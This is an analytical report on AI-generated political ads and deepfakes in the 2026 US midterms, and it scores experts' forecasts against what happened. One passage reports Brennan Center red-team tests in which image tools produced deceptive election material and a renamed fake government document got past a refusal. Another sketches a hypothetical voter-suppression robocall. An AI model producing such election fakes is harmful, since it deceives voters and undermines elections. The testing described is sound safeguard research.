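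Some candidates outside the Republican Party also used AI-generated imagery. Harry Dunn, a Democrat who ran for Congress in Maryland, briefly showed AI-generated men labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs at a fairground stall, Axios reported. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo, a former Democrat running as an independent, appeared in an AI-generated ad as a subway conductor and a window washer. Neither example fabricated statements by an opponent. Around 200 campaigns also used CampSight, a progressive group's tool for monitoring chatbots' answers to voters about candidates.

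Some Republicans rejected the more deceptive uses. Wisecup said AI should be a "parody tool" and that he didn't want to pass off synthetic footage as real. FP1 had made videos in which AI-generated people, including a woman holding an alligator in a swamp, praised Trump's tax and spending law, but Wisecup said the firm "would never run" such an ad in a real campaign and preferred testimonials from real people. Other operatives warned Axios in April that voters might see the makers of deepfakes as dishonest or dismiss the ads as more AI slop.

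### Whether it helped to campaign against AI

Talarico turned his refusal to use AI into a campaign message. One of his ads, which accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" to data centres, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." In another, he said he didn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough."

There is no good evidence that protesting about a deepfake won Talarico votes. He did about 6 points better than other Democrats in Texas, but Paxton's scandals could account for all of that. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a police report after her opponent's campaign posted a deepfake of her cheering for new taxes at a football game. She won by 5.09 million votes to 4.49 million, a slightly smaller lead than the Democratic candidate for attorney general had, so her complaint didn't obviously help, though one race is very weak evidence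 either way.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how the "made by humans" notice on Talarico's data centre ad affects voters. Researchers could show the ad to some people with the notice and to others without it. Greenwood reported that in the Ipsos study of commercials, most viewers who learned that an ad was AI-generated said this didn't change their opinion of the brand, although 79% thought companies should disclose their use of AI. This suggests that the notice might gain a politician little by itself. It may help more when an opponent has just released a deepfake, because it reminds voters of the deception.

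Democrats may have gained more from AI as a political issue than from avoiding it in their ads. Days before the election, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together launched $4 million of ads against four House Republicans who had voted to block state AI laws (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). The group also paid for polls, in which voters in those districts trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable. The polls measured trust on one issue rather than votes, and they don't show that voters cared how a campaign made its ads.

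Refusing AI cost Talarico very little. If filming takes 3% of an ad's budget, it is worth the money as long as a notice that the ad was made without AI makes it even slightly more persuasive. A Democrat with $30,000 for a state legislative race would lose most of her airtime if she refused AI. Franz thinks Democrats may eventually find AI-generated ads too compelling to ignore, and it would make sense for those with little money to adopt them first.

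### Why campaigns rarely learn what worked

Republican strategists told NPR after the election that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, and that data gathered in 2026 would help them target later ads. They had a reason to say this whether or not the ads worked, because few consultants would tell clients after a heavy defeat that the money was wasted.

Making AI ads now probably does help campaigns prepare for 2028 in some ways. Consultants have had months of practice with the tools, and 83% of them now use AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Campaigns also have records of who watched each ad to the end, who clicked and who donated, which should make it easier to reach likely donors in 2028.

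Those records are much less informative about votes, because ballots are secret and a campaign that shows an ad to every voter it wants to reach has nobody left for a control group. A style that worked in 2026 could also easily fail in 2028. Hewitt and colleagues found almost no feature of an ad that consistently predicted its success from one election to the next.

Wisecup's method shows how hard it is to learn from experience alone. He taught Gemini his style with 125 of his award-winning ads so that it would recognise what wins elections and prizes. But juries give prizes for craft, and a winning campaign's ad may not have helped it win. So a high grade from Gemini may mean only that a script resembles his earlier work.

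People also tend to judge an ad by how the candidate does. In June, when Pratt seemed likely to reach the general election in Los Angeles, *Time* described his AI ads as "often effective". After more votes were counted and he was eliminated, Washington Monthly (2026) joked that natural intelligence might still have an advantage over the artificial kind, although the ads had not changed.

Better evidence often stays private because campaigns don't want to show their opponents which ads work, and firms don't want to warn clients about ads that failed. Hewitt and colleagues' analysis of the Swayable tests appeared in 2024, four years after the last election it covered. Many of the companies that publish results sooner sell ad testing.

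Consultants also have little financial reason to find out whether AI ads work. Campaigns usually pay them to make ads and buy airtime, whether or not the ads change any votes. An agency that uses AI to make an ad in a day but charges its normal fee can keep much of the savings. A careful experiment might show that the client should have bought fewer ads.

The consultants' trade association is trying to protect the use of AI in ads. According to Raw Story, it wants a national standard that would replace state laws and require labels only on ads that use AI to deceive. Its director of advocacy, Julie Sweet, argues that labels can make honest ads look untrustworthy. Experiments support this, but the change would also remove a reason not to use AI. In the earlier example, a label that made an ad 10% less persuasive would cancel the entire saving from using AI for a campaign with $620,000 to spend.

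## What was predicted before the vote and what happened

Forecasters were mostly right about how campaigns would use AI in 2026. The worst outcomes they described, such as a fake deciding an election, don't seem to have happened, though hardly anyone checked the small races where such outcomes were most likely. Experts gave similar warnings in 2024, but much less of what they warned about happened that year.

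### The fears of 2024 and the reviews afterwards

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum warned that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies". A *Washington Post* headline from April, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024), read "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them." By contrast, Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* predicted that AI would worsen existing threats but would probably not create new kinds.

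Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 39 of them, they found no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

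Those costs suggest that the people behind the fakes didn't need AI, but a fake that costs little to make can still change votes. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared, but their data covered how people used AI, not how voters responded. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US result, mainly because so little data existed on how it affected voters.

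False claims about the 2024 vote relied mostly on text posts and old or misleadingly edited footage, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024). Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who tracks political deepfakes, told Tuquero that no "massive eleventh hour campaign" had misled people about polling places. He partly credited precautions. Days after a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and OpenAI stopped its tools from making images of real people.

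OpenAI rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates, but Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, considered its ban on political uses ineffective and said that such uses were widespread. If they were right, this precaution explains little of the calm.

### Which reasons for calm no longer held

Campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-generated ads in 2024 and at least $187 million in 2026, so limited use of the technology was no longer a reason to think voters were safe.

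CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* said that a year of rapid improvement had produced deepfakes "capable of fooling even well-informed voters". Many of the 2026 fakes were still crude or openly cartoonish, but often because their makers wanted them that way.

Campaigns had also become less restrained. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, studied why they had made so few harmful fakes in 2024. In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), he said the main reason was that staff and consultants thought voters would punish a candidate for deepfakes. By December 2025, he thought that belief was "crumbling", partly because of the White House's own AI-generated videos.

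Some outside protections were also gone. The Brennan Center (April 2026), a legal institute at New York University that studies elections, described the federal system that had protected the 2024 vote as "substantially dismantled". Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

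In the Reuters Institute article, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay accepted that AI could make false content more plentiful and more lifelike. They still expected little effect on elections, because people have limited attention and mostly seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe. They argued that AI can improve a video but can hardly make people trust whoever posted it. The 2026 midterms were a much harder test of this argument than 2024 was, and nothing in the results clearly contradicts it.

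### The warnings about 2026

Isabel Linzer, Harper's colleague, said in December 2025 that people had "only seen the tip of the iceberg" of AI's impact on elections, and that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up". *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) had already said that the success of 2024 should not "be mistaken for stability". Harper expected campaigns in both parties to keep abandoning their restraint in 2026.

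Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, predicted in February 2026 that there would "undoubtedly be an increase of negative attack deepfakes". He was right, though his company benefits from alarm about deepfakes. The Biometric Update article that quoted him, *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*, presented fakes that would keep people from voting as a greater concern. It described a synthetic video of armed men outside a polling place and a Spanish voice message, supposedly from a county elections office, hinting that voters without the right papers could be questioned. It also warned that a false notice about polling hours in one district could affect a close race without drawing national attention.

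Officials mostly warned about weak defences. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said in November 2025 that his office didn't know "whether we can rely on CISA", the federal election-security agency (OPB, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, 2025). Two months before the vote, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, both Democrats, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security that "time is running out" (NPR, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*, 2026). They wanted the department to release more than $39.6 million that Congress had set aside for election security.

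In March, Schiff told Reuters that the potential to misinform people and damage the credibility of elections "very much risks being supercharged". Political strategists told Reuters that AI-generated videos could be persuasive. Reuters also noted that the disclaimer on an ad with an AI-generated James Talarico was easy to miss and that many state laws didn't cover ordinary social media users.

In August, Brennan Center vice president Lawrence Norden described the results of the center's tests of chatbots and image tools in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Every chatbot disputed every election conspiracy theory the researchers presented, even under repeated pressure. But every image tool produced at least some deceptive election material. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government document only under the name "Department of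 Hypothetical Security", and another version then changed the name to the real Department of Homeland Security.

Norden's colleague Abdiaziz Ahmed reported in October that significant flaws remained (*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). *The Atlantic*'s Toluse Olorunnipa called the results of such safeguard tests "ominous" (quoted in Political Wire, *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms*, 2026). The tests showed that people could easily make a convincing picture of ballot fraud, but they couldn't show whether anyone would make one or whether voters who didn't already suspect fraud would believe it.

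Norden made one of the best forecasts of the campaign. He said he would bet his money that there would be conspiracy theories about the 2026 election, and that they would repeat "the same tropes" as in every election since 2018.

Fewer people publicly predicted that little would happen. *AI and Elections*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called it "unlikely" that deepfakes would meaningfully affect election results, but also said that 2026 could be the year AI's harmful effects "come to full fruition". Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported for NPR in September that it was unclear whether the ads would turn out voters, though NPR's headline in November was much more definite.

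Headlines were often vaguer than experts' predictions. In June, the Washington Examiner expected deepfakes to play a "significant role". In October, The Fulcrum published *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), and Padmanabhan (2026) published *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms*.

### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
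|---|---|---|---|
| Attack deepfakes would become more common | Colman, in Biometric Update | Right | Strong |
| Both parties' campaigns would keep losing their restraint | Harper, in Route Fifty | Right about Republicans, much less so about Democrats | Fairly strong |
| Deepfakes could fool well-informed voters | CivAI | Probably right about the best ones | Moderate; no published test used 2026 ads |
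| Viewers would miss disclaimers, or see none | Reuters | Right; over 70% of ads known by mid-October had none | Strong |
| Fakes could confuse or deceive voters | Experts, in Reuters | Probably happened, to an unknown number | Weak |
| AI-generated ads could persuade voters | Strategists, in Reuters | Nobody measured it | Weak |
| A local fake could affect a close race | Biometric Update | No known case | Weak |
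| Fakes would misdirect voters or scare them away | Biometric Update | No well-documented large case | Weak to moderate |
| Foreign states would use AI to interfere | Center for Democracy and Technology, in Route Fifty | They tried; effect on votes unknown | Strong on attempts, weak on effects |
| Deepfakes would damage trust in elections | Schiff, in Reuters | Nobody measured it | Very weak |
| Election falsehoods would repeat old themes | Norden, in Hendrix | Right in the published fact-checks | Moderate |
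| Deepfakes would not meaningfully change results | R Street Institute | Consistent with the results | Moderate against a large effect, weak against a small one |
| Deepfakes would play a "significant role" | Washington Examiner | Too vague to score | – |
| AI disinformation could be among the "biggest threats" | The Fulcrum | Too vague to score | – |

Most of the predictions with strong evidence are about what campaigns and foreign operators did, which outsiders can partly see. The evidence is weak for both optimistic and pessimistic predictions about what voters thought.

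Almost any result would fit the prediction of a "significant role", from $187 million in spending to a stolen Senate seat. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports a survey in which more than 40% of political consultants thought AI would "fundamentally transform" their profession. That prediction is also too vague to test, because the consultants gave no date and no measure of transformation. Linzer's iceberg comparison has the same problem, though her organisation also made claims that people could check.

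Many of the other warnings used words like "could" and "risk", which makes them hard to prove wrong. A warning that a decisive deepfake could happen, for example, isn't refuted if none does. If forecasters had given probabilities, readers could at least compare a forecast of 2% with one of 50%, although it would take many elections to tell which forecaster was better calibrated.

By October, Solender (2026) had declared in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the warnings about deepfakes were proving correct. His examples show that deepfake ads were running. A Republican super PAC had shown a synthetic Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments without disclosing its use of AI, which Georgia law didn't require. An ad in Pennsylvania showed a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro boasting about fast-tracking data centres after receiving political contributions. But most people who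 feared such ads were worried about their effect on voters, which Solender's examples don't address.

#### False claims about voting

Many false claims about voting spread in 2026, but the best-documented ones did not depend on AI. In the last week of the campaign, posts claimed that touchscreen machines were switching votes from Democrats to Republicans. Officials blamed user error and badly calibrated screens and said complaints were no more common than in past years, according to AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026). On election day, a real fault in ballot scanners in Westchester County, New York, prompted baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes, according to AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Two days later, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter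 Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) traced supposed footage of a new fraud investigation to a 2024 press conference.

All three fact-checks fit Norden's bet. They also fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that people who want to believe in fraud will accept ordinary material. But three fact-checks aren't a representative sample. Fact-checkers choose claims that many people have seen, so they might miss a false polling notice that circulates in one neighbourhood, like the one Biometric Update imagined.

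AI may also have given voters wrong instructions by accident. Bode and Groome report that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were usually accurate 92 to 95% of the time, and less often when people asked in Spanish. They also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, between 1 and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. Many surely asked about something else, and a slightly wrong answer doesn't usually stop anyone from voting. Still, these errors might have misdirected more people than any deliberate fake, and they got much less attention before the vote.

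### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

The disaster that some people feared from AI in the 2024 election didn't happen. The warnings may have been wrong, or they may have helped to prevent it. The 2026 election offers a rough way to compare these explanations, because several of the precautions had weakened while the use of AI had grown enormously. If the precautions had been the main reason there was no disaster in 2024, more harm should have been visible in 2026.

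No such harm was obvious, which is some evidence that the precautions mattered less than Schiff thought. It isn't strong, because other precautions had grown. The number of states with laws on AI in political ads had risen to more than 30. Hendrix had heard state election officials agree over the summer that the states had made up for much of the lost federal help and were ready. Norden pointed out that almost every American vote now has a paper record, which officials can check if someone circulates a fake video of rigged machines.

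The Brennan Center's 2026 warning seems to have changed little before the vote. The center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its study, and Norden said they were receptive, but its follow-up tests in October still found serious gaps. The companies may have fixed other problems, but refusals by AI tools probably don't explain why no fake ballot picture was decisive in November.

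Simon and the two Democrats in Congress warned that defences were weak. That warning was correct if the states had less help than before, even if nobody exploited the weakness during the election.

Schiff's fear for the credibility of elections was neither clearly wrong nor clearly averted, since nobody measured whether AI content had reduced trust.

### What two quiet elections can rule out

If every national election has the same probability, p, of including a fake that changes who wins a race, the chance of two elections in a row without one is (1 − p)². That chance is 64% if p is 20%, and still 25% if p is 50%. By the usual 5% standard, two elections without a decisive fake rule out only values of p above about 78%, and hardly anyone had predicted that one was that likely.

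Even this limit assumes that 2024 was a fair test. If campaigns and operators used too little AI that year for it to count, only one election is relevant, and the limit rises to 95%.

It may be more realistic to think about individual races. If 20 races in each election are close enough for a fake to tip, and each has a 1% chance of a fake that succeeds, the chance of at least one decisive fake per election is about 18%. The chance of two elections without any would be 67%, but the chance of at least one over ten elections would be 87%. Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan point to a long run of failed predictions going back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. That record is a good argument against mass deception, but it is much less informative about rare decisive fakes.

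A fake might decide a close election by keeping voters at home, without changing their minds about the candidates. For example, a candidate for a state legislature could be about to win by 100 votes when, on the morning of the election, 5,000 of her supporters receive a message in the voice of a county official saying that their polling place has closed because of a shooting. If 3% of them stayed at home, she would lose 150 votes and the race. Unlike an ordinary attack ad, the message would have to work for only a few hours, and there would be little time to correct it.

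There are good reasons to expect such cases to be rare. Many people vote early, so a last-minute fake can't reach them in time. Whoever makes it has to guess which race will be close, and most guesses would be wrong. Officials can respond quickly through local news, and many recipients would check the claim or vote anyway. The New Hampshire robocall was roughly this kind of attempt, and Schneier and Sanders thought it made little difference. They also mention fake audio about election rigging that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Fakes timed this way worry people most, but the effect of this one remains unclear.

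The known cases also leave out any that nobody noticed. If each election had a 50% chance of a decisive fake, and people recognised only half of such fakes, there would be a 56% chance of two elections passing without a known case. Investigators would be most likely to detect a fake sent as a phone message, because they could use call records to identify who received it and public records to check whether those people voted at a lower rate than their neighbours.
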